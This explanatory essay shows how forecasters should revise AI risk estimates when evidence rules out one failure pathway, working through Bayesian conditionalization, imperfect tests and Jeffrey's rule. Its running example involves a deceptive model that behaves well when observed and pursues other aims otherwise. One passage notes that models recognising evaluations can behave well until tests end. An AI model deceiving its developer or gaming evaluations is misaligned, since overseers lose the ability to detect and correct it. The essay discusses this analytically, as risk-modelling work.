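# How forecasters revise AI risk estimates after a failure pathway is ruled out

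## Estimates of AI failure and the pathways behind them

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence often estimate the chance that AI will cause serious harm. That harm could come about in several ways, and evidence sometimes rules one out. For example, a long series of tests may find no trace of some dangerous behaviour, or a new safeguard may make a certain attack impossible. Forecasters then need to revise their estimate or have a reason to leave it unchanged. Probability theory gives a rule for updating the estimate, but experiments on topics much simpler than AI suggest that people often don't follow it.

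### The overall estimate

An overall estimate is the probability that a given failure happens by any route. It is hard to interpret unless the failure and the deadline are specified. The estimates in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* vary widely with the definition of failure. The institute polled its standing panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. For an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by the same date, the median was 1% assuming slow AI progress and 5% assuming rapid progress.

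Definitions can also mislead in less obvious ways. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a 2020 poll of 75 safety and governance researchers, counted any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have avoided. A reader pointed out that this technically covered a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-behaved AI would have prevented it. The surveyors had meant to include such cases but conceded that respondents may not have understood the question that way.

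Risk in the stricter sense is the probability of a threat multiplied by its expected severity. An overall estimate of AI failure covers only the probability. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, a book chapter on existential hazards, is limited in the same way.

Forecasting panels put the same questions about AI risk to many respondents, including "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Surveys reach more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) collected answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Individual researchers and writers also publish their own estimates, usually of the probability of the worst outcomes, half-jokingly called "P(doom)". These estimates vary widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and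 P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites 99% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero from Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher. Safety teams inside AI companies assess the danger from one particular model, and often give a grade instead of a percentage.

The estimates inform decisions about how much to spend on safety research, whether to release a model and whether to regulate. Field warns that unfounded scepticism could be catastrophic and that undue alarm could mean missed opportunities. For many of these decisions, a total risk estimate is not enough because it doesn't show where to spend the money. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a disagreement about priorities: one work that models the major pathways to a catastrophe from superintelligence recommends making that whole subject a research priority, while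 another recommends putting resources elsewhere first. A finding that rules out one pathway is therefore relevant to both the total estimate and the division of effort.

### Pathways, listed and unlisted

A failure pathway is one way an AI failure could happen. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which includes a database of AI risks, takes the term from Yampolskiy's earlier taxonomy, where a pathway is a set of causal conditions that lead to AI causing harm. The taxonomy sorts pathways by when the system became dangerous and what made it dangerous. For example, using a language model to write fake news for political gain falls under "post-deployment" and "on purpose".

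Doing arithmetic with these estimates requires a stricter definition of a pathway, in which the failure occurs whenever the pathway does. "A deceptive model acts against its developer and so brings about the failure" is a pathway in this sense, but "a deceptive model exists" is not, because the developer might catch the model in time.

One way to make a list of pathways complete is to divide the possibilities logically. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts events in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone by whether a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself intended to kill. Events without such intent form a fifth pathway. *TASRA* (2023) similarly uses an exhaustive decision tree to divide societal harms into six types. Every possible case fits somewhere in such a scheme, but the branches are very broad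 and can include mechanisms that nobody has imagined.

A list of concrete mechanisms is easy to picture but almost certainly incomplete, so the forecaster adds an entry for all unlisted pathways and gives them one shared probability. That probability can be large. Researchers in the 2020 poll were asked to suppose that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide their probability among five named scenarios and "other scenarios". The median for "other scenarios" was 20%, while the medians for the named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%.

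### A running example

The following figures are invented. A forecaster gives a 20% probability to a serious AI failure within some fixed period, and divides it like this:

| Outcome | Probability | Share of the 20% |
|---|---|---|
| A: a deceptive model acts against its developer | 8% | 40% |
| B: people misuse AI | 5% | 25% |
| C: an accident in automated systems | 4% | 20% |
| Unlisted pathways | 3% | 15% |
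| **Any failure (the overall estimate)** | **20%** | **100%** |
| No failure | 80% | |

A deceptive model (pathway A) behaves as its developer wishes while it is under observation and pursues some other aim when it gets the chance. Out of 100 equally likely futures, 80 have no AI failure, 8 have a failure caused by a deceptive model, and the rest are divided among the other pathways in the table.

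In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the experts who were worried about AI put the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The four lines add up to 20% only because they do not overlap. Suppose that a deceptive model hands a weapon design to a terrorist, who uses it. Deception and misuse both play a part, and a forecaster who counted that future under A and again under B would get too large a total. The general formula takes the overlap out again:

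P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)

The example avoids the correction by counting each failure once, under the pathway that first causes it, so the terrorist's attack belongs to A. The 8% is therefore the probability that a deceptive model is the first cause of the failure, and it excludes failures in which deception only plays a later part.

In real forecasts, the pathways are seldom so distinct. One stated limitation of the 2020 poll was that its scenarios overlapped. In the 2026 panel, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others rejected that premise and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. Forecasters who disagree on this point will classify the same future differently.

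### Prior, posterior and conditional probability

A prior is a person's probability before seeing a piece of evidence, and a posterior is their probability afterwards. The forecaster's 20% is a prior with respect to any news about deceptive models. The forecaster's estimate after taking in that news is a posterior, and it becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing supposing another is true. It is usually written P(X | Y), where the bar means "given". The order of X and Y matters a great deal. In the example, P(A | failure) is 8 out of 20, or 40%, which is the chance that a deceptive model was the first cause if a failure happens. P(failure | A) is 100% by the definition of a pathway.

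Forecasting panels use conditional probabilities to separate disagreements about how AI will develop from disagreements about its dangers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 given slow progress and given rapid progress by 2030. The median expert answered 2% for slow progress and 10% for rapid progress. Someone who accepted both figures and thought the two scenarios were equally likely and the only ones possible would have an unconditional estimate of 6%.

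### Built estimates and direct estimates

The forecaster in the example could have reached 20% by two quite different routes, and the table would look the same.

On the first route, the forecaster estimates the risk from each pathway separately, say 8% for deceptive models and 5% for misuse, and then adds them to get the total. Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* presents a web tool for this, from a project at the 2026 AI Safety Camp. The user starts from a danger and a time frame and works down a tree that branches on whether AI makes the danger worse, whether most of the danger comes from one AI or many, and, if one, whether that AI has any internal model of the harm it is causing. At each node the user enters how likely the scenario is and how likely the catastrophe is given the scenario. The tool multiplies the two and adds up the products. According to a follow-up post with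 the same main title, for the sum to be valid, the branches at each level must exclude one another and their probabilities must add to 100%, so a user who raises one branch has to lower another.

Splitting AI failure into separate pathways can change what people believe. Herrington's group had given little thought to powerful and otherwise well-aligned AIs that make mistakes, but the exercise led them to consider that pathway and to think it significantly more likely than before. Some readers of the post disputed the choice of branches. They thought the question about the AI's internal model had no bearing on the risk, and one of them thought a question about how fast AI capabilities will grow was missing.

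On the second route, forecasters estimate the total probability first. A survey respondent, who may or may not have specific scenarios in mind, gives a probability of an AI catastrophe. Pathways come later, as illustrations. Critch and Tsimerman write their stories mainly to answer the question "But how?", which they say keeps coming up in policy debates. Someone who answers it with a vivid story about a deceptive model has not necessarily based their probability on that story. The 62% from the 2026 panel also looks like a direct estimate, at least as the institute reports it. The likely causes are roughly ranked, with errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks at the top, but none is assigned a share of the 62%.

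A direct estimate could rest on evidence other than pathways. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, separates specific scenarios from "general evidence", its label for evidence of existential risk from AI that does not point to any particular scenario. The first item it lists is expert opinion. A forecaster might also reason from the record of other powerful technologies, or from a broad picture of what AI is. In Field's survey of 111 AI experts, beliefs fell into two clusters, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent. The first was associated with the view that people overstate catastrophic risks. This fits the idea that a general outlook often comes before any list of pathways. But it is weak evidence about how anyone arrives at an estimate, because Field measured agreement with statements, not probabilities, and only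 about a tenth of those invited took part.

Direct estimates of a broad outcome and its specific causes need not add up, even roughly. Grace and colleagues asked one group of researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. They asked another group about the same outcome from one cause, human inability to control advanced AI systems. Anyone answering both questions consistently would not give the narrower one a higher probability. Yet the median was 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one, as in the 2022 survey. No respondent saw both questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. The means were closer, at 16.2% and 19.4%, and with answers this scattered a median can easily shift from one round number to the next. Still, the respondents are very unlikely to have reached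 the broad figure by adding up narrower ones.

Many estimates mix the two methods. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's why*, a forecaster tried to state every assumption behind the number. The sequel, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, describes the earlier calculation. The forecaster combined probabilities for eleven separate claims into a figure of about 37.5%, which "seemed far too high", then corrected for bias and for factors outside the model to reach 3.38%. The final number reflects both the individual claims and a direct sense of what the total ought to be. If evidence ruled out one of the eleven claims, it would not be obvious how far to lower the 3.38%.

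A forecaster who is unsure which kind of estimate they hold can ask whether their total would have been lower if they had never thought of pathway A. If so, they used the 8% to arrive at the 20%. Otherwise, they settled on the 20% first and then guessed that pathway A accounted for 8 percentage points of it.

Suppose evidence excludes A, so that its probability falls from 8% to zero. The forecaster may be tempted to keep the overall estimate at 20%, on the grounds that a serious failure was fairly likely and A was only one way for it to happen. The eight points then move to misuse, accidents and the unlisted pathways. Subtracting them instead gives 12%, and all eight points go to no failure. A forecaster who thinks 20% is too high and 12% too low has to decide how to divide the eight points between the remaining pathways and no failure.

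## The probability rule for an excluded pathway

Forecasters can reallocate pathway A's eight points by counting futures. In the running example, evidence that excludes pathway A removes 8 of the 100 equally likely futures and leaves 92. Twelve of the 92 still contain a failure, through misuse, an accident or an unlisted cause, so the new overall estimate is 12/92, or 13.0%.

For an overall estimate T and a pathway with probability a, the same count gives:

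new estimate = (T − a) / (1 − a)

The numerator is the probability of failing in some way other than A, and the denominator is the total probability of all the outcomes the evidence leaves possible.

This is a case of proportional updating, which philosophers call conditionalization. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes three steps. The forecaster first sets the probability of every possibility that conflicts with the evidence to zero, then multiplies the other probabilities by a common factor so that they sum to 100%. Finally, the forecaster adds up the relevant ones to get the probability of any broader event. Here the common factor is 1/0.92, or about 1.087.

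| Outcome | Before | After excluding A |
|---|---|---|
| A: a deceptive model acts against its developer | 8% | 0% |
| B: people misuse AI | 5% | 5.4% |
| C: an accident in automated systems | 4% | 4.3% |
| Unlisted pathways | 3% | 3.3% |
| **Any failure (the overall estimate)** | **20%** | **13.0%** |
| No failure | 80% | 87.0% |

Of A's eight points, about seven go to no failure and about one goes to the remaining pathways.

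### Why the answer is not 12%

Before A is ruled out, the probability of a failure with some other cause is 20% − 8% = 12%. That is 12 out of 100 possible futures, but ruling out A removes 8 of them and leaves 92.

A forecaster who still settles on 12% has to raise the probability of no failure to 88%. Before the news, no failure was 16 times as probable as misuse (80% against 5%). Afterwards it would be 17.6 times as probable (88% against 5%). But ruling out deception gives no reason to change that ratio, because a failure through deception is absent both from a future with misuse and from one in which nothing goes wrong. Keeping the estimate at 20% would distort the ratio in the other direction, and by much more, because misuse and the other remaining pathways would gain eight points between them while no failure gained none.

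Philosophers also defend the rule with an argument about betting. A "Dutch book" is a set of bets that a person finds acceptable one by one but that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose a perfect test is about to reveal whether A will occur, and the forecaster plans to stay at 20% if the test excludes it. Today the forecaster should be willing to sell two tickets at what looks like a fair price:

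- for $12, a ticket that pays $100 if a failure happens by some pathway other than A;
- for $1.60, a ticket that pays $20 if A occurs.

That brings in $13.60. If the test shows that A will occur, the $12 ticket is worthless and the forecaster owes $20 on the other one. If the test excludes A, the forecaster now thinks the $12 ticket is worth $20 and will buy it back at that price. Either way, the forecaster loses $6.40. A forecaster who plans to drop to 12% loses 96 cents through similar trades in the opposite direction. One who plans to move to 12/92 cannot lose in this way.

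The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes two objections to this argument. A person who hates gambling might reasonably refuse all such bets, and avoiding a sure loss of money seems to be a practical reason to follow a rule about belief, not a reason to think the resulting beliefs are more accurate. Some philosophers therefore defend conditionalization by appealing to the accuracy of estimates instead.

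### The estimate must fall, and by how much

The overall estimate before the evidence is a weighted average. If A occurs, failure is certain. If A does not occur, the probability of failure is the new estimate. So:

T = a × 100% + (1 − a) × new estimate

In the example, 20% is 8% of 100% plus 92% of 13.0%. When T is below 100% and a is above zero, one of the two figures in the average lies above T, so the other has to lie below it. The algebra gives the size of the fall:

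T − (T − a)/(1 − a) = [T(1 − a) − T + a]/(1 − a) = a(1 − T)/(1 − a)

Every factor on the right is positive when a is above 0 and T is below 1, so the fall is never zero.

Someone who gives A 8% and would still say 20% after excluding it should have started at 26.4% rather than 20%, because 8% + 92% × 20% = 26.4%. They can stay at 20% only by admitting that one of their earlier numbers was wrong. This holds whether they built the original 20% from pathways or estimated it directly, as long as they held both the 20% and the 8%.

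The size of the fall depends heavily on how much other risk there is. This is what excluding the same 8% pathway does to five different forecasters:

| Overall estimate before | After excluding A | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2% | 7.8 |
| 20% | 13.0% | 7.0 |
| 50% | 45.7% | 4.3 |
| 90% | 89.1% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 98.9% | 0.1 |

A forecaster at 99%, the figure Field attributes to Yampolskiy, is therefore right to barely change that estimate when an 8% pathway is ruled out. The estimate would fall to 50% only if the excluded pathway had a probability of 98%.

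The fall also equals a multiplied by the new probability of no failure, here 8% × 87.0%, because removing one danger prevents failure only when nothing else goes wrong. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) reports how well people handle this structure. About 2,000 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent catastrophes. Humanity has to survive all three, so its overall chance of survival is the product of the three survival probabilities. Raising the chance of surviving one catastrophe from 4% to 9% therefore improves overall survival more than raising another from 40% to 80%, since 9% × 40% is larger than 4% × 80%. Participants spread the money too evenly and paid too little attention to how bad each risk was to begin with. Because they were setting budgets rather than revising probabilities,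 this is only indirect evidence that people would misjudge the size of the fall.

How the risks combine matters little when they are all small. In a forum comment, Elga considered survival probabilities of 90% and 99%, and found that a small improvement in the lower one was worth only 10% more than the same improvement in the higher one. Plain subtraction is also almost right when the overall estimate is low. If A made up 40% of the sceptics' 0.12% estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, both subtraction and the exact rule would lower it to about 0.072%.

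### What the rule assumes

The derivation uses two facts. The first is that if A happens, a failure happens, so every future with A can be removed from the failure count. The second is that the forecaster has learned only that A will not happen. The formula for the total does not include the other pathways, so it holds however they relate to A or to one another.

The pathways may overlap, as when a deceptive model gives a terrorist a weapon design. Suppose such cases account for 2 of A's 8 percentage points. A forecaster who also counts them under misuse will write 7% for B, and the four entries will add up to 22%, although the overall estimate is still 20%. Excluding A gives 13.0% as before, but the entry for misuse now falls from 7% to 5.4%, because the exclusion also removes the cases that involve both deception and misuse.

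The result doesn't require independence either, though independence makes it easy to see. Suppose A has a probability of 8%, another pathway has a probability of 13%, and neither affects the other. The chance that neither occurs is 92% × 87%, or about 80%, so the overall estimate is again about 20%. Excluding A leaves the other pathway's probability at 13%.

The condition that the forecaster learned nothing else is harder to satisfy than it looks, because being told a fact can carry more information than the fact itself, as Grünwald and Halpern point out in *Updating Probabilities*. They show that the simple rule is safe exactly when the forecaster was equally likely to receive the report in every future in which it is true. For example, a report that excludes A should be equally likely in a future with misuse and in one without any failure. *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) adds that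 this condition always holds when the possible reports divide up all the outcomes without overlapping. A perfect test of whether A will happen meets that standard if the result is reported either way, but a developer that publishes only its reassuring results may not meet it.

The reason a pathway is excluded can also be evidence. Conditionalization keeps the proportions among the remaining possibilities fixed, but Yablo (2026) argues in *Fine-Grained Evidence* for a more flexible update when people learn how a claim is true while learning that it is true. If researchers exclude A because they have found that training never gives models hidden aims, that finding could also change the probability of accidents. The forecaster should then update on the whole finding, because 13.0% accounts only for the exclusion of A.

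### Excluding several pathways in turn

If further evidence excludes misuse and then accidents, the forecaster applies the rule again each time, using the current probabilities. In the second round, the forecaster uses 5.4% for misuse instead of the original 5%.

| Excluded so far | Overall estimate | Unlisted pathways | Unlisted share of the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.0% | 3.0% | 15% |
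| A | 13.0% | 3.3% | 25% |
| A and B | 8.0% | 3.4% | 43% |
| A, B and C | 3.6% | 3.6% | 100% |

The order makes no difference. Excluding all three at once removes 17 futures and leaves 83. Of those, 3 contain a failure, so the risk is 3/83, or 3.6%.

The probability of the unlisted pathways rises only slightly. Their ratio to no failure stays at 3 to 80 throughout, because none of the evidence favors one over the other. However, they go from being the smallest entry in the table to being all of the remaining risk. An error in that 3% made little difference to the original estimate, but if the right figure was 6% (with 77% for no failure), the last line of the table should read 7.2%.

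For some machines, the last line could be close to zero. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that engineers in fields such as nuclear power and aerospace can often specify and bound the ways a system fails. The same is not true of frontier AI systems, which are general-purpose and operate in open-ended environments. If a forecaster excludes every pathway on a list of AI failures, the remaining estimate is therefore only as good as the original guess about what the list left out.

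### Excluding a condition

Safety researchers who test a model for deception are usually trying to find out whether the model is deceptive. Call that condition S. It is not a pathway, because some futures with a deceptive model end well, and evidence against S removes those along with the bad ones. If F stands for the failure, the formula becomes:

P(F | not S) = [P(F) − P(F | S)P(S)] / [1 − P(S)]

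If P(F | S) were 100%, S would be a pathway and this would reduce to the earlier rule. Otherwise the forecaster needs to know how likely S is and how likely failure is when S holds, neither of which is in the table of pathways. Users of Herrington's web tool enter these two numbers at each node.

If the forecaster gives a 25% probability to the model being deceptive, 25 of the 100 futures have a deceptive model and 75 do not. All 8 failures through A fall among the 25. If no other failures occur in those 25 futures, P(F | S) is 8/25, or 32%. The other 12 failures then fall among the 75, and learning that the model is not deceptive brings the overall estimate to 12/75, or 16%.

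But misuse and accidents can also happen in a world with a deceptive model. Suppose they and the unlisted pathways cause 3 more failures among the 25. Then P(F | S) is 11/25, or 44%. That leaves 9 failures among the 75, so the new estimate is 12%.

Plain subtraction also gave 12%. The figures match because the other pathways now cause failure in 12% of futures both with a deceptive model (3 out of 25) and without one (9 out of 75). If the other dangers are equally common in both groups, ruling out the deceptive model removes A's eight points and leaves the rest unchanged. So 12% can be right when a condition is excluded, although it is wrong when a pathway is excluded.

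Excluding a condition can raise the estimate. Suppose the forecaster had assigned a 50% probability to the model being deceptive, and A was the only way to fail in those 50 futures. Then 8 of them (16%) would end in failure, compared with 12 of the other 50 (24%), and ruling out deception would raise the estimate from 20% to 24%. This could happen if developers who suspect their model of deception become so careful that they avoid every other kind of accident. The case is strange but consistent with the rules of probability. The estimate falls only if P(F | S) is higher than P(F), and a forecaster has to check this instead of assuming it.

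Engineers use fault trees to distinguish the two kinds of exclusion. Jackson and colleagues explain that a fault tree starts from an undesired "top event", such as damage to a reactor core, and traces how component failures, human errors and outside events could combine to produce it. A minimal cut set is a combination that is enough to produce the top event and has no unnecessary parts, so it is a pathway in the strict sense, which a single component failure often is not. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) applied the method to AI. The nodes in its tree include events, such as an attempt to build a self-improving AI, and conditions, such as the presence of a technology that keeps the AI safe. When a node in such a tree is ruled out, the pathway rule applies only if that node alone is enough to produce the catastrophe.

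*Importance Measures from Complex Reliability Simulations* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2025) models a system of two parallel lines, each with a pump and a valve. A line stops if either of its parts fails, and the system fails if both lines stop. Over 24 hours, each pump has a 6.9% chance of failing, and the whole system has a 1.28% chance. Treating one pump's failure as a pathway would mean subtracting 6.9% from 1.28%, which gives a negative probability. The subtraction is wrong because a failed pump leads to system failure only about 11% of the time, since the other line usually keeps running. If one pump could never fail, the formula for conditions gives a system risk of about 0.5%. The failure of both pumps is a pathway, with a probability of about 0.48%, so the exclusion rule applies to it directly and lowers the risk to 0.8%.

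Borgonovo and Smith estimate such effects by simulating the system many times. To estimate the effect of making a part perfectly reliable, they take the runs in which that part happened not to fail and count how many ended in system failure. A forecaster does the same by hand when striking out 25 of 100 futures and counting the failures among the other 75.

### When the failure has already happened

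The reasoning so far concerns a failure that may or may not happen. An investigator who arrives after a failure can discard the 80 futures without one and has to work out which pathway was responsible. The pathways' probabilities then add up to 100% and equal the shares in the original table: 40% for A, 25% for misuse, 20% for an accident and 15% for something unlisted.

If the investigator finds that a deceptive model was not the cause, the total stays at 100%, because 1 − T is zero in the formula for the fall. All 40 points go to the remaining causes. Misuse rises from 25% to 25/60, or 41.7%, an accident to 33.3%, and the unlisted causes to 25%. In the forecast, the same exclusion raised misuse only from 5% to 5.4%.

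*Category-based updating* (Zhao and Osherson, 2014) opens with a crime and eight suspects, one of whom must be guilty, so their probabilities sum to 100%. David, at 18%, turns out to have an alibi. A Bayesian divides each of the other seven probabilities by 0.82, which raises Albert's, for example, from 17% to 20.7%. There is no possible outcome in which the crime never took place, so David's 18 points can only go to the other suspects.

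A search for a lost object works the same way. *Belief revision as probability elimination*, by Yudkowsky and So8res, gives the example of socks that have an 80% chance of being in one of eight equally likely dresser drawers and a 20% chance of being elsewhere in the room. After six drawers turn out to be empty, 40 points of the original probability remain. Half of those points belong to the places outside the dresser, so the chance that the socks are there has risen from 20% to 50%. An investigator of an AI failure should likewise assign more probability to unlisted causes as listed ones are ruled out. Once deception and misuse are ruled out, there is a 43% chance that the cause was something nobody had named.

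Engineers have a separate measure for the backward-looking quantity, called Fussell-Vesely importance. Borgonovo and Smith define it as the probability that a part had failed, given that the system has failed. In their example, it is 61% for each pump and 41% for each valve. These figures add up to more than 100% because the system cannot fail until at least two parts have failed, so they are not shares of the blame like those in the investigator's list.

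A forecaster who keeps the overall estimate at 20% after excluding A is mistakenly using the investigator's arithmetic. Holding the total fixed means multiplying the probability of each remaining pathway by 20/12, which raises misuse from 5% to 8.3%. The investigator multiplied by 100/60, which is the same factor, but this was correct because a failure had certainly happened. The forecaster still has 80 futures in which nothing goes wrong, and most of A's probability should be reassigned to them.

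## What a finding of "ruled out" establishes

The forecaster in the running example moves from 20% to 13.0% on evidence that rules out pathway A completely and bears on nothing else. Few real findings are so conclusive or so narrow. Tests miss things, and teams don't publish everything they find. Evidence against a deceptive model may also bear on the risk of misuse. Sometimes engineers have only added a safeguard against A, which doesn't show that A is absent. Most of these complications justify a smaller revision than the exclusion rule gives, though some justify a larger one.

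### Tests that can miss

The detection probability, d, is the chance that a test would have revealed a pathway if it were present. Suppose a test for A has a detection probability of 80% and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 futures, 80 contain a failure through A. The test would catch 64 of those and miss 16, so a clean result removes 64 futures and leaves 936. The failures among them are the 16 that the test missed and the 120 with some other cause. The new overall estimate is 136/936, or about 14.5%.

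With a for the earlier probability of A and T for the earlier overall estimate, the same count gives:

new probability of A = a(1 − d) / (1 − ad)

new overall estimate = (T − ad) / (1 − ad)

| Detection probability | A after a clean result | Overall estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 13.0% |
| 95% | 0.4% | 13.4% |
| 80% | 1.7% | 14.5% |
| 50% | 4.2% | 16.7% |
| 20% | 6.5% | 18.7% |
| 0% | 8.0% | 20.0% |

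The formula also works backwards. A forecaster who lowers an estimate from 20% to 19% after a clean result is treating the test as if it would have caught A only about 15% of the time, which could well be right for a weak test.

False alarms matter much less when the result is clean. If the test would also have flagged a tenth of the futures without A, a detection probability of 80% gives 14.7% instead of 14.5%.

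Estimating d is hard. Researchers can measure something like it by deliberately training a model to deceive and checking whether their test catches it. But d in the formula refers to models that would go on to cause a serious failure, and those are probably harder to catch than a model trained to deceive for a test, because they also have to get past every later check. A model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over, which lowers d. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from ordinary use much better than chance.

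More tests help only if they miss A for different reasons. Suppose two tests each have a 50% chance of detecting A. If their misses are independent, together they would catch A 75% of the time, and two clean results would lower the estimate to 14.9%. If both tests always miss A in the same models, the second clean result leaves the estimate at 16.7%.

A forecaster who is unsure of d can use its average for a single test. If d is equally likely to be 90% or 10%, the average is 50%, and one clean result again gives 16.7%. A second clean result from the same test gives 16.0%, rather than the 14.9% that using 50% again would give, because if A is present and the test has already missed it once, d is probably 10%.

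### A fruitless search

Opening drawers one at a time, as in the search for the socks, is also a test that can miss. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) poses the same problem, with the same numbers, about a lost letter that may be in a desk. Opening four drawers and finding nothing tests the claim that the letter is in the desk, with a detection probability of 50%.

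The "hope function" tracks two probabilities as the search goes on. The long-run one, L, is the chance that the letter is in the desk at all. The short-run one, S, is the chance that it is in the next drawer. If L₀ is the probability at the start and i of the n drawers have turned out to be empty, then:

L = L₀(n − i) / (n − L₀i)

S = L / (n − i)

The first line is the formula for A after a clean result, with i/n in place of d.

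| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 10% |
| 1 | 77.8% | 11.1% |
| 4 | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 33.3% | 33.3% |

The two columns move in opposite directions. Falk and colleagues point out that police searching house to house for an escaped prisoner are right to become more alert at each successive door, but less sure that he is in the neighbourhood.

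Testers looking for a deceptive model could be in the same position. Suppose A's eight points are spread evenly over eight situations that might trigger the model, and a team checks the situations one by one with a perfect test. After seven clean results, the probability that the eighth situation is the dangerous one has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.08%, while the overall estimate has fallen from 20% to 14.0%. The team has some reason to be more nervous about the last test, but it should still lower its overall estimate.

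The study tested whether people see any of this without being taught. Thirty-six psychology undergraduates and 25 high-school students each answered two problems, one about the long-run chance and one about the short-run chance. One problem was about the desk and the other about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Some versions asked for numbers and others only for the direction of change.

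Nobody got all the numbers right. The students did better on direction. Of the 61, 35 had the long-run chance falling and 27 had the short-run chance rising, but only 12 had both. In 81 of the 122 answers, the student had held one of the starting figures constant. In 43 of these, the student kept the long-run chance at 80% however many drawers were empty. In the other 38, the student kept the chance per drawer constant. Keeping it at 10% would put the chance for the whole desk at 70% after one empty drawer, 40% after four and 10% after seven, which falls too steeply.

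A forecaster who excludes A and stays at 20% is making the first of these mistakes, and one who subtracts eight points and says 12% is making the second. The students' explanations suggest why both are attractive. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" Falk and colleagues think many of the students treated the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what they knew. All of the students had studied some introductory statistics, and several compared the search to lotteries or births. They had learned that past coin tosses don't affect the next one and applied that lesson to the search, where past results do matter.

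The study is small, and its problem about misplaced letters is very different from estimating AI risk. But people have the same difficulty with other problems. Teigen and Keren (2007) adapted the bus problem and tested 16 versions of it. In their adaptation, a bus leaves early on 10% of days and is more than ten minutes late on another 10%. Fred arrives on time and waits ten minutes without seeing it. The bus either left early or is more than ten minutes late, and these were equally likely, so his chance of catching it is 50%. Most people answered 10% or 90%. They had trouble removing the middle 80% and rescaling the remaining probabilities, as the exclusion rule requires.

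Falk and colleagues also made the desk problem easier by redrawing the desk with ten drawers, two of them locked, so that the picture showed the 20% chance that the letter was elsewhere. In one survey, 18 of 54 people then answered correctly. In another, 48 of 109 people got the long-run version right and 73 got the short-run version right. None of these people, in either survey, solved the bus problem that came next. For a forecaster, the locked drawers correspond to the 80 futures without a failure, which are easy to forget because they don't fall under any pathway on the list.

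### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Sometimes there is no test whose detection probability anyone could state. For example, a researcher might spend a week reading a model's transcripts and come away thinking A is much less likely, but be unable to say exactly which observation changed their mind.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. His *Bayesianism with a Human Face* describes a listener who knows that a recording of Shakespeare is by either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud but has no idea which. Once the voice starts, the listener is about 90% sure that it is Gielgud. Something definite about the sound justifies the change, but the listener can't put it into a sentence and apply the ordinary Bayesian rule to that sentence.

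Jeffrey's rule starts from the new probability, wherever it came from, and works out what else has to change. If q is the new probability of A, then:

new overall estimate = q × 100% + (1 − q) × 13.0%

Suppose the researcher's reading lowers A from 8% to 2%. The overall estimate becomes 2% plus 98% of 13.0%, or 14.8%. Each percentage-point reduction in A lowers the total by about 0.87 points, so evidence that halves A lowers the total by half as much as evidence that reduces A to zero. For a test with a known detection probability, the rule gives the same answers as the table above.

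The rule assumes what Jeffrey calls "rigidity" and psychologists call "invariance". The evidence may change how likely A is, but not how likely a failure would be without A. In the example, that second figure has to stay at 13.0%. If the transcripts also made the researcher think the model was careless, the chance of an accident would rise and the formula would give too low an answer.

Psychologists have tested whether people's beliefs follow this pattern. Zhao and Osherson (2010), in *Updating beliefs in light of uncertain evidence*, collected probability judgments about one of Jeffrey's examples, in which a person sees something only by candlelight. A second experiment used two other scenarios, one where the assumption seems justified and one where it doesn't. The judgments roughly conformed to Jeffrey's principle, and a repeat of the second experiment with 330 people recruited online gave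 similar results. These findings are mildly encouraging, but the experiments tested the assumption behind the rule, and someone could satisfy it and still get the averaging wrong.

Other work suggests that people often skip the averaging. In *Categorical Belief Updating Under Uncertainty*, Dewitt, Li and colleagues (2021) told 225 people about two early-warning tests for cancer, a blood test and a scan. The blood test had the better record. For a new patient, the blood test was positive and the scan was negative, and nobody yet knew which was right. Each test was informative and contradicted the other, so a Bayesian would lower the estimated accuracy of both. Most participants instead either raised their estimate for the blood test and lowered it for the scan, as if the blood test were certainly right, or changed neither estimate. Dewitt and colleagues interpret both responses as the result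 of a yes-or-no decision about whether the evidence is good enough to count.

These participants were judging the accuracy of a test, not the probability of a disease, so the comparison with forecasting is loose. If forecasters do behave like this, few will end up near 14.5%. Some will treat a test with an 80% detection probability as a complete exclusion and lower their estimate to 13.0%, and others will decide that it proves nothing and stay at 20%.

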